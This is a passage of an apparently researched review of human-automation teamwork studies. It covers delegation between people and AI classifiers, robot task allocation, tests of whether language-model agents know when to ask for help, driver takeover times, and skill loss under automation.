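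A robot experiment came closer to changing roles during the work. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of dividing a job with 14 activities between a person and a robot. One method based the division on the task's constraints and the distance between the person's hand and each piece. In that case, 31% of participants worked out the rule, 38% said they could not understand why the work was divided that way, and 30% had paid no attention to the division.

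People who can't tell why they were given a task will find it hard to predict the next one. That may not matter much on a short assembly job, where the pieces are in plain view and the robot sets the pace. The timings are also limited evidence, because the job ended after a fixed number of robot actions. It therefore took almost the same time with everyone, and a better division of work would hardly have shortened it.

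### What kind of interchange the results support

The experiments support the different senses of "interchangeable" to different degrees.

| Evidence | Sense of "interchangeable" that it bears on | Support |
|---|---|---|
| *Teaming with Technology* | Trading tasks during the work | Modest gains, partly from comparisons with manual work |
| Base-defence experiment | Either a person or software can fill a role | Some support, but the gains came from preassigned roles |
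| Gao and colleagues | Any member can do any task | Useful when work arrives in surges, though all the members were people |
| Johnson and colleagues | Either the person or the agent can do any task | Possible, but with more errors when they don't share information |
| Nargund and colleagues | Trading tasks during the work | People can do it, but with no evidence of better results |
| Mullins and Fiore | Trading tasks during the work, mostly between people | Better efficiency from alerts and reassignment together |
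| Nikolaidis and Shah | Trading places in training | Smoother teamwork afterwards, in fixed roles |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | None, since nobody traded roles | Favours a clear structure |
| *TeamBench* | None, since the test kept roles apart | Shows a cost of strict separation |
| *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* | Dividing tasks during the work | Possible, but many people didn't understand the division |

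None of the individual experiments here let a person and a machine pass overall command back and forth during a job. The chess players came closest to an equal partnership, but the person still decided on every turn who would do what.

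## Whether people or machines divide the work better

The chess players decided when to swap jobs with the AI. Software might have chosen better or worse moments. Whoever divides the work has to estimate how well each team member would do each part. Image classification is a convenient test of this because every image is a separate case with a known answer.

### Sharing out a hundred images

For *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues asked 449 online workers in August 2018 to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Each photograph came with ten possible labels, and a correct answer earned five cents. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier that gives every label a score, which can be read as the estimated chance that the label is right.

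Some participants worked alone, while others had an extra button that passed an image to the AI. Those with the button knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers, and they earned the five cents whenever the AI was right. The researchers also tested inversion, in which the AI decides which images to pass to a person.

| Who classified the images | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
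| People who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, passing some images to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling: the person or the AI is right | 89.9% |

The button for passing on images raised people's accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A participant who pressed it for all 100 images would have scored 77%, more than participants averaged when they chose which images to pass on.

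The AI passed an image to a person if its score for the best label was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise kept it. The AI's scores were realistic on average, since they implied that it would get 76.9 images right and it got 77. The exact threshold mattered little, since the team's accuracy stayed above 84% with any threshold from 65% to 81%.

However, nobody in the experiment received an image from the AI. The 146 people in the inversion group classified all 100 images, just like the people working alone. The researchers then paired each of the 146 with the AI and calculated what the team would have scored under the rule. Only three of these pairs would have done worse than the AI alone. The comparison is fair because everyone did the same work, but it can't show how people behave when they know that software is choosing their cases.

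An example with invented numbers shows how far the choice of images could explain these results. Suppose an AI gets 90% of 70 easy images right and 47% of 30 hard ones. Alone, it gets 63 + 14 = 77 right. If it passes the hard images to people who are right 72% of the time, the team gets 63 + 22 = 85. Now suppose people divide the work instead and hand the AI 30 images at random. If they are right 71.7% of the time, they get about 50 of their 70 right and the AI gets 23 of its 30, for a total of 73. These totals are close to the real ones.

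The rule applies the calculation for switching members to one case at a time. If p is the chance that the member holding a case gets it right, h the chance that the other member would, and c the cost of the handover in correct answers, handing over pays if

p < h − c

Fügener and colleagues set c to zero and h to 71.7% for every image. The people with the button had to make the same comparison in the other direction, and they also had only an average for their partner. The result therefore depended mostly on metaknowledge, meaning how well each side could estimate its own p.

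### Why teaching people a good rule barely helped

To test whether the participants had lacked a good rule for delegating, Fügener and colleagues recruited 453 more people and asked them to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image they rated below 4. For the rest, the computer enforced this rule.

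People given the advice delegated 34% of their images to the AI, compared with 13% for those who delegated freely, but their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy to 77.5%, about what the AI scored alone.

Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lacked metaknowledge. Participants were willing to use the AI and delegated in line with their own certainty, but their certainty had almost no relation to difficulty among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people got right. For the 59 easier images, people felt surer about those that more people got right.

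This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the participants knew something about their limits. When they delegated freely, they were right on 87% of the images they kept and felt certain about, but on only 43% of those they kept with the lowest certainty. If people under the enforced rule also got 87% of their own images right, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received, much lower than its usual 77%. That would mean that images people found hard were often hard for the AI too. The AI's real accuracy on these images may be higher, since some people under this rule seem to have claimed full certainty to keep their images.

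The 89.9% ceiling also suggests that the person's mistakes overlap somewhat with the AI's. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6.5% of images (0.283 × 0.23), and the ceiling would be 93.5%. So even a person with excellent metaknowledge would gain less from delegating than the averages suggest.

Feedback did not help either. In 2021, Fügener and colleagues showed some participants the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated about 12% of images, the same as participants without feedback, and were no more accurate. But both groups scored only about 54%, and the researchers thought that people recruited during the pandemic were more careless, so this is weak evidence that people can't learn to delegate.

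Better information about the partner may help people divide the work where a general rule did not. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to judge whether each of twelve Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, or to leave the judgement to an AI. Some participants could look up how income varied with characteristics such as age and occupation, some could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with those characteristics, some could look up both, and some neither.

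Seeing both kinds of information raised the team's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with seeing neither. Either kind alone raised it by less than three points, which could be chance. People who saw both did not delegate significantly more cases than those who saw neither, so they seem to have chosen better which cases to delegate. They could estimate the rule's p and h for each case instead of relying on averages. The income data may also have helped them judge the cases they kept.

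### People who receive cases from an AI

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a live test with 196 people, which the earlier experiment had lacked. Their AI had learned from earlier human answers to predict whether a person would classify a given image correctly. It handed an image to the person when it rated the person as more likely than itself to be right, so it used a separate value of h for each image.

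People who received the AI's selection got 84.5% of their images right, compared with 67.1% for people who received a random selection. The AI would have got only 60% of the images it selected right. Counting the images the AI kept, the team got 80.0% right, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The gain was smaller than in the simulated inversion, partly because the AI seems, from these figures, to have handed people only about one image in six.

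Participants who knew that the AI had selected their images also enjoyed the work more, rating their satisfaction at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among people given random images. People who received the AI's selection without knowing it gave almost the same rating, 3.62. Being assigned work by software did not seem to bother participants, at least during the ten-minute task.

Hemmer and colleagues attributed participants' higher satisfaction to greater confidence in their own ability. But they measured confidence after the task, when participants may have sensed that they had done well on images that suited them. The experiment also had no condition in which people passed images to the AI, so it can't show whether the AI or people divide the work better.

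### A robot that plans the work

Images can be sorted one at a time, but when a team plans a shared job, giving a task to one member changes what everyone else should do. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues studied this kind of planning in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), using a Lego model made from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and check each kit before building it. It consisted of the participant, a human assistant and a robot that could fetch but not build.

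Each of 24 participants tried three arrangements: allocating every task themselves, choosing only their own tasks and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot allocate everything. In all three, the robot's software worked out the order of the tasks.

| Who allocated the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
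| The participant and the robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Gombolay and colleagues found that the team was slower when the human participant had more say in dividing the work. They had expected people to prefer sharing the decision, but participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work and least willing when they had to assign it themselves. One participant said planning for three team members was a headache.

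The job suited software well. Three members could fetch each of the eight kits and two could build it, so there were 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, ways to allocate the tasks, ignoring their order. The software could search for a good plan in seconds, while participants wrote theirs on paper. Planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds the team saved by leaving the allocation to the robot. The participants planned the whole job only once, so practice might have narrowed that gap.

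People also divided the work differently with a robot than with another person. Those who could choose their own tasks took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and worked at the robot's speed, and participants took on about 11% less work than the software's plan gave them. Gombolay and colleagues suggested that people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others need, and that this bias may be worse with a robot.

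The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes in a laboratory, and the robot did not threaten their jobs. Factory workers might feel differently after a year of taking assignments from one. A participant who preferred to allocate the tasks called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Others wanted the robot to assign tasks but let a person overrule it, an arrangement the experiment did not test.

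### Changing the division during the work

The Lego result seems to conflict with Calhoun's review, which mostly favoured letting a person change the division of work (adaptable allocation) over letting the system do it (adaptive allocation). According to the National Academies, adaptable allocation had the advantage in workload, task performance and people's preferences.

Another review, *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), found more mixed results across 14 studies, mostly of driving and aviation. Overall performance tended to be better when the system changed the division of work, at least in normal conditions, while situation awareness and trust tended to be better when the person did. The findings on workload conflicted. One study that relied on people's own ratings found a lower workload when the person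 was in control, while another that also used objective measures found the opposite. The set of studies is small, and some found no difference in performance.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the Lego job, the software planned with times the researchers had measured for each person, and nothing unexpected happened, so making a good plan was mostly calculation. A pilot or driver may notice something the system can't detect, such as a cyclist about to turn, which makes the person's choice more valuable.

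People who change the division of work themselves can prepare for the change, but they have to find time to make it. Saghafian and colleagues report that operators with control over the automation changed it as little as possible and might recognise too late that they needed help. An automatic change is therefore most useful when the workload rises suddenly. In the Lego experiment, participants planned before the work started, but planning was slow, so the robot had an advantage even without an emergency.

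The studies also measured different things. Gombolay and colleagues recorded how quickly the team finished and how people felt about it, but did not test whether participants could reorganise the work if the robot stopped halfway through. The Army pilots in the flight simulator understood the situation better when they decided on changes themselves. Completion times may not reveal that advantage until something fails, so a machine can divide the work more efficiently and still leave the person less prepared.

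People's preferences are a poor guide to performance. Saghafian and colleagues describe research in which more automation improved everyone's results, but people who were good at controlling their attention still preferred less automation. The Lego participants, however, were glad to give up a tedious job. Whether people want control of a task probably depends on whether they enjoy it.

### Whether current models know when to ask

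Researchers wrote the rule for when Inception v3, an old classifier, hands over images. Agents built on language models can decide for themselves when to ask a person for help, but tests in 2026 suggest that they often decide badly, in different ways.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a comment. A model could act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. The person's decision counted as correct by definition, so h, the person's chance of being right, is 1. The model should therefore pass a case to the person when p, its own chance of being right, is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, c is 0.25, and the model should hand over any case where its chance of being right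 is below 75%.

The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, to study the decision to pass on a case separately from the models' self-knowledge. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The researchers estimated that two other models would have passed on more than half of their cases even with perfect accuracy. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

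Models made better choices when they were given the costs and time to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training brought a smaller model close to 100% when it was given the accuracy figure, but only to about 84% without it, because the model made up an estimate. The training had taught the model to apply the rule, which is easier than recognizing its own limits.

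An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each altered so that several instructions were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask questions of another language model, which played the part of a person and answered only relevant questions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask.

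Those completion rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because an agent had to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four on only 13% of its attempts, if the gaps are independent. Even so, no model resolved more than 61% of the gaps in the database tasks or 37% in the programming tasks. Training helped here too, as a smaller model learned to ask better questions, and what it learned on one type of task carried over to the other.

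Other models ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert in exchange for a deduction from their score. A correct answer earned one point. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the deduction is 0.2 points, for example, a model should ask when its own chance of being right is below 75%.

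Under the largest penalty, a model lost at least 1.5 points for consulting the expert, so its score was negative even when the expert was correct. A wrong answer of its own scored zero. The seven models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 did so more than half the time under a similar penalty.

The seven models had some metaknowledge, since they asked for help more often when they were less confident. But they largely ignored the expert's stated accuracy. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the rate at which they asked for help changed by at most six percentage points, although the rule called for an increase of at least 42.

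In a separate test with eight models, You and colleagues had a simple program, rather than the models, choose whose answer to use by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy and the price. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices, with the same answers available. A cruder program that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well. At any given price, the cruder program sends either every question to the expert or none, so in this test a properly calculated fixed allocation beat a flexible one chosen by the models.

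### Authority or advice

The machines that divided the work better than people did had little freedom in how they did it. People chose the image classifier's rule and threshold, and designers programmed the Lego software to minimise working time. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that inversion means a loss of human control, but a person could still set the threshold, inspect the results and switch the arrangement off. The experiments therefore support adaptive allocation only under a rule that people have written and tested. The tests of language models are a reason not to let an agent decide as it goes along who should do what.

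A machine might do just as much good by advising people on how to divide the work as by dividing it for them. People who received advice about delegating images did almost as well as people whose images the computer passed on automatically, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the advice concerned how certain people were themselves, and didn't show them which images the AI was likely to get right. A better experiment would suggest the machine's division of the work to one group and impose the same division on another.

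The time needed for approval depends on the job. A person can look over one plan for a Lego model before the work begins, move a task or two and approve the rest. This keeps most of the time savings and lets the person add information that the software lacks. *Teaming with Technology* also found healthier trust when people could see the system's changes and quickly override them. Approving the allocation of every image would take much longer, because the person would have to look at each one and could classify it in almost the same time.

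When there are many similar cases, it makes sense to let the machine allocate them within a limit and to check a sample. If an AI keeps 1,000 images a day and should be right on 95% of them, a person who checks 100 at random would expect to find about five mistakes. There is less than a 1% chance of finding 12 or more at that accuracy, so finding that many would be a good reason to raise the threshold or take the sorting away from the AI until somebody has found the cause.

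## Whether a person can take over a role they have not been performing

When an AI that sorts images begins to fail, taking the task away from it helps only if someone else can do it. People usually can, because each image is a new case and most people can tell a dog from a cat. Taking over is harder for a pilot or driver, who must continue what a machine started while the aircraft or car is already moving. Fitts and colleagues suspected in 1951 that people who had only been watching would do this badly.

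All three ways of dividing the work depend to some extent on a person being able to take over. Where roles are fixed, the person who supervises a machine is often also its backup. Where tasks move between people and machines, a person takes over each time a task is handed back. Full interchange demands the most, because a person may have to take back a whole role, including command, after hours of following the machine's orders.

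### How people fall out of the loop

The National Academies trace the problem to three causes: people are poor at monitoring and may misjudge how far to trust the machine, the automation gives them little feedback, and people become less engaged. If the operator of the base-defence station lets the software run the patrols, the operator's attention is the first thing to shift. Tasks are usually automated to free a person for something else, so the operator answers the radio and fills in the log.

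The operator gets less feedback once software takes over the steering. When the operator steered vehicle seven by hand, it responded slowly in mud, so the operator could tell that the track was getting worse. Now the software corrects for the mud, and the map shows only a dot moving at its usual speed.

Operators also become less engaged when they watch the software pick routes. Picking each route themselves makes them think about fuel, gaps in the patrol and the state of the tracks, but when they only watch, they can stop thinking about these things and nothing goes wrong until the software fails.

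Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured the first of these changes by tracking where people looked. Participants did three tasks at once for 90 minutes, with one of the tasks automated. They spent less and less time looking at the automated task when the automation never failed, and more and more when it never worked. When the automation ran without a break, people also looked less as their trust grew.

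In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures of either kind when they were busy. When the system raises a false alarm at the north gate, the operator sees an alert and can check the camera. When it misses an intruder, no alert appears, so the operator may have no signal to take over when it matters most.

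Whether automation reduces awareness seems to depend on what people do with the attention it frees. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who turned to other tasks had lower situation awareness than in manual driving. But drivers with a reason to stay attentive have sometimes understood the traffic better with automation, probably because they had attention to spare. Awareness may therefore still fall when automation is introduced so that people can do something else.

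### From noticing to acting

To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. Researchers have timed parts of this sequence in drivers, because carmakers want cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then alert the driver to take over. The time budget is the interval between that alert and the moment the driver must have control.

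In a 2014 simulator study, Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over. The table shows the times for the seven-second limit, an average takeover time from several studies, and the distance a car would cover at 120 km/h.

| Time after the request | What has happened | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | The driver has looked at the road | 30 metres |
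| 1.8 seconds | The driver's hands have touched the wheel | 60 metres |
| 2.1 to 4.1 seconds | The average driver has taken over | 70 to 137 metres |
| 7 seconds | The time budget has run out | 233 metres |

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared manual driving with taking over from an automated car under two time limits. Drivers with less time decided and reacted faster but generally worse. Those given five seconds looked up after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5, but drivers can have both hands on the wheel without knowing why they need to take over.

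A meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference. The average time and the spread between drivers rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver are likely to make some drivers take over very late.

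A design based on the average driver can therefore fail many people. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 80 take over in 2.5 seconds, 15 in five seconds and five in ten seconds. The average is 3.25 seconds, but a system that allowed seven seconds, more than twice the average, would still leave five drivers without control when the time ran out. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues make the same objection to designing for the average in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. They also cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what they had been doing. The shorter times therefore show how fast people can take over when they must, which is faster than they would choose to.

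These conditions are also favourable. The car's request alerts the driver to the problem, but the driver gets no request when the automation has missed the problem. Most drivers have had years of practice at the task they are resuming, and they can see the road through the windscreen. The operator of a dozen vehicles would have to find out where each one was and what it had been doing, which could easily take minutes.

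### When more automation makes recovery harder

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different amounts of automation. They divided a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by amount of automation and by result. They then calculated how far the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, compares every possible pair of conditions. When there are no ties, it is

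τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Values range from −1, meaning every increase in automation went with a worse result, to 1, meaning every increase went with a better one. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (average −0.29), though individual experiments had conflicting results. Onnasch and colleagues call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

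The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems before and after this change, the average correlations (tau) were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured a return to manual work, and the correlations printed for each one suggest that the −0.90 comes from just two of them, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Tau also measures how consistently performance fell, not how many seconds or errors a breakdown would add.

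The explanation is still convincing. A person who has to choose an action must first look at the situation, and choosing gives them some idea of what should happen next. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that fits this explanation. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with software that helped them deal with faults. At the lowest level of automation, the software guided them in finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. At the highest level, it also made the repair unless the student objected within 45 seconds.

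The software gave no help in 10% of the trials. In these trials, students used to the middle or highest level of help did worse, while those used to the lowest level performed more consistently. Students at the middle level still carried out the repair themselves, but they no longer had to work out what to do. Leaving people a decision to make may therefore protect their performance better than leaving them only the actions to carry out.

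Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings about levels of automation can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, where the behaviour of the whole system is hard to foresee. Their caution is reasonable, since all but four of the 18 experiments used students. A trained crew has procedures and colleagues that a student in a laboratory lacks, but it also works for many more hours, which gives its attention more time to lapse.

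The NRC reports advice that designers should weigh the trade-off against how often the automation will fail. If b is the extra benefit of more automation in a normal shift, f the chance of a failure during the shift, and L the extra loss when a less prepared person has to recover from it, more automation pays only if

b > f × L

Suppose that letting the software choose repairs saves ten minutes a shift, but each failure then leads to 20 more hours of lost production. The change saves time overall if the software fails less than once in 120 shifts.

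However, reducing f may increase L. According to Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which the National Academies quote, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

Better automation can be worth having even if it makes the operator less likely to catch failures. If a system fails ten times in 1,000 hours and the operator catches eight of the failures, two go uncaught. An improved version might fail only once in 1,000 hours, but with an operator who has almost stopped looking and has a 30% chance of catching the failure. An average of 0.7 failures would then go uncaught. Assuming that the operator still catches 80% would give a figure of 0.2, making the system look more than three times safer than it is.

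A 2004 study by David Kaber and Endsley examined the level of automation separately from the time people spent under it. According to the National Academies, the level mainly affected people's situation awareness, while the time mainly affected their workload and, with it, their readiness to take risks. This complicates the case for swapping roles as a safeguard, because giving an operator ten minutes of manual work in every hour changes the time under automation. If Kaber and Endsley are right, it should do more for workload than for awareness, and a designer who wants an alert backup should leave the person more of the decisions throughout the hour.

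### Do spells of manual work keep people ready?

Supporters of adaptive allocation have long hoped that it would keep people both alert and practiced. Prinzel (2003), in the NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, wrote that it promised to improve vigilance and situation awareness and to maintain manual skill. If it does have these effects, a team should swap tasks occasionally even when nobody is overloaded.

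The experiment usually cited on this question is in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants worked at a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel while automation handled the engine gauges, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed.

In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to automation. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over. For the remaining participants, the gauges stayed automated throughout. All participants detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had the chance to take over detected significantly more failures than before, and the improvement lasted into the later blocks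 of automated work.

The NRC puts the improvement at about 66%. This is relative to the starting level, so people who start low can still be unreliable afterward. For instance, people who had been catching 30% of the failures would now catch about 50%, which is too few for an operator who is the only backup.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave people repeated five-minute manual spells with about 20 minutes of automation between them. People detected more malfunctions during the manual spells, but the benefit did not last once the automation resumed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, returned the monitoring task to people halfway through the experiment and found no significant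 effect.

| Experiment | Manual work | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) | One spell of 10 minutes in a 90-minute experiment | People detected more failures |
| Jones | Repeated spells of 5 minutes | No lasting improvement in detection |
| Stader and colleagues | One spell, halfway through | No significant change in detection |
| Avril and colleagues | Planned spells over 90 minutes | People's looking habits drifted much less |

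Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. Jones divided 54 participants between two arrangements and three levels of reliability, leaving nine people in each combination. Five minutes may also be too short. Stader and colleagues had 60 participants but were also comparing screens and software versions, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The result from Avril and colleagues is more encouraging, but someone can look at a gauge regularly and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

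Even the most favourable result covers only the first step of a takeover. Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people noticed that the automation had failed, not whether they could work out the cause and recover a damaged aircraft. The experiment also cannot show why the spell of doing the task helped. It may have taught people what a faulty gauge looks like, or the interruption may only have reminded them that the gauges were there. If it was only a reminder, a well-timed question on the screen might help as much.

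The NRC found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive allocation helps people manage failures, and called the support "quite limited". The pooled benefits of moving tasks mostly concern work in which the automation was working properly. There is even less evidence about moving a whole role. An operator who supervises twelve vehicles and steers one of them for ten minutes would stay familiar with that vehicle but learn very little about the other eleven.

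Periods of manual control also have drawbacks. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no drop in performance when 24 non-pilots returned to manual control after short cycles of automation. But *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) argues that cycling between manual and automated control is a poor long-term policy because each handover carries a penalty. Both could be right, since a penalty too small to detect in a short experiment might matter over hundreds of handovers.

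Moving tasks may be more useful after something has gone wrong. The NRC describes an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which people controlled three unmanned aircraft and sometimes faced an event that the automation could not handle. They automated more of the work that the event had not affected and did the affected part themselves. They handled the event no better than people without this choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the tactic works. It still makes sense as a way to find time for a takeover, because an operator who has to rescue one aircraft can first hand the others over to the automation.

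### Sharing control or trading it

Another answer is to avoid takeovers altogether. Engineers say that a person and a machine trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) sets out a debate that de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink had held in front of students for ten years.

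Defenders of sharing favour haptic control, in which the software applies a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver keeps hold of it. The wheel still turns the car directly, so if the software misreads the lane markings and pulls to the left, the driver can feel the pull and resist it. Because the driver never stops steering, the software does not have to issue a takeover request and the driver does not have to reach for the wheel. This is meant to keep the driver involved and ready for the moment when the software reaches its limits.

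The opponent argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. Shared control has shown only small improvements over driving by hand, as de Winter and Dodou noted in 2011. It also gives up much of what people want from automation, since a driver who must keep steering can't do anything else. And a tug on the wheel is ambiguous, because the software may have detected a hazard or made a mistake. A driver who guesses wrong will fight a correct manoeuvre or follow a bad one. The pilot and autopilot at Nagoya were both acting on the same aircraft, and this did not prevent the crash.

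Automatic emergency braking, where the car takes control from the driver just before a crash, is one of the opponent's best examples. It suggests that control passes more easily from person to machine than the other way. The braking system has been measuring the distance to the car in front all along, so it doesn't have to rebuild awareness when it takes over, as a driver who has been reading messages would. The same is true of the fighter system that steers the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot is unconscious. A machine can therefore back up a person well at tasks that a person would struggle to take over from it. Fitts and colleagues proposed something close to this when they wanted equipment to monitor controllers.

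De Winter and colleagues compromised on the view that trading control works better in simple surroundings and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. That is plausible, because the software rarely needs help on an empty motorway, while in heavier traffic it may need help too often and too suddenly for a handover. But they found only a few experiments that compared the two directly, and they discussed only driving. Sharing control is also impossible for much of the work in a mixed team, since one operator can't keep a hand on the controls of a dozen vehicles.

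The NRC describes an intermediate arrangement planned for a reactor made by the company NuScale. Automation would carry out the start-up in several sequences, and the operators would check that each one went correctly before deciding to start the next. They would therefore never go long without having to understand the state of the plant. The account dates from before the company had finished the design, so it shows how engineers hoped to keep operators involved but gives no evidence of how well this worked.

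A handover can also happen in steps. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, predicts that pilots will be better able to recover if help increases or decreases gradually and reversibly than if it switches abruptly, except when harm is too close to wait. A car might similarly slow down and return the steering first, then control of the speed a few seconds later. Midwood leaves the prediction for researchers to test, and it could fail because each extra step adds another state that a busy person can misread.

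### When the skill has gone

A person may notice a problem and fully understand it, yet lack the skill to take over the role. Losing either awareness or skill makes a takeover fail. Awareness can fade in half an hour and return after a few minutes of careful looking, whereas skill fades over months and no alarm or display will restore it in time.

The more advanced the machine, the more the team depends on the person in an emergency, and the less practice that person has had. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Emergencies also tend to be the hardest cases, because the machine handles the easy ones.

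In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead. When they returned one or two years later, they did worse in their first 15 minutes than at the end of their training. Other research found that people generally retain such tracking skills well but more readily forget procedures made up of separate steps. A pilot who rarely flies by hand might therefore still be able to keep the aircraft steady but forget the order of actions after an unusual failure.

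Evidence that automation itself causes such losses is scarce. De Winter and colleagues explain that a proper test would have to follow two groups over a long period, one using the automation and one agreeing to do without it, and few organisations would accept that. Most of the existing evidence is correlational. If pilots who often fly by hand do better in a test, the practice may have helped them, or good pilots may enjoy flying by hand.

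Studies of changing allocations have hardly measured long-term skill. A 90-minute experiment can show attention fading, but its participants have just learned the task and have had no time to forget it. The National Academies cite one study in which mixing manual and automated work helped people retain a skill. The NRC describes another, by Manzey and colleagues, in which students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had used the highest level of automation showed some sign of controlling the system less well after the automation failed. They had used it for far less time than an airline pilot uses an autopilot, so the result is only a hint about what might happen over a career.

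Teams can practise a skill without swapping roles on the job. A pilot can rehearse an engine failure in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm and the instructor can repeat the failure as often as needed. Ordinary periods of manual work are less useful for this because they usually happen when conditions are quiet and the automation is working. An operator who steers a vehicle by hand every Tuesday morning, for example, may mostly practise in daylight on a dry track. NuScale planned for its operators to do some automated tasks by hand occasionally, and the NRC also recommends simulator training that includes examples of automation failing.

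Training can teach people about the automation as well as the task. The NRC cites a study of trainee operators at a simulated chemical plant. Some trained mostly by hand, some mostly with a high level of automation, and some with a different level in each trial. The last group understood the automation's role best. As with the cross-training of Nikolaidis and Shah, the benefit came from changing roles during training, so a team could get it even if it kept its roles fixed during the real work.

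### Taking over work that one could never do

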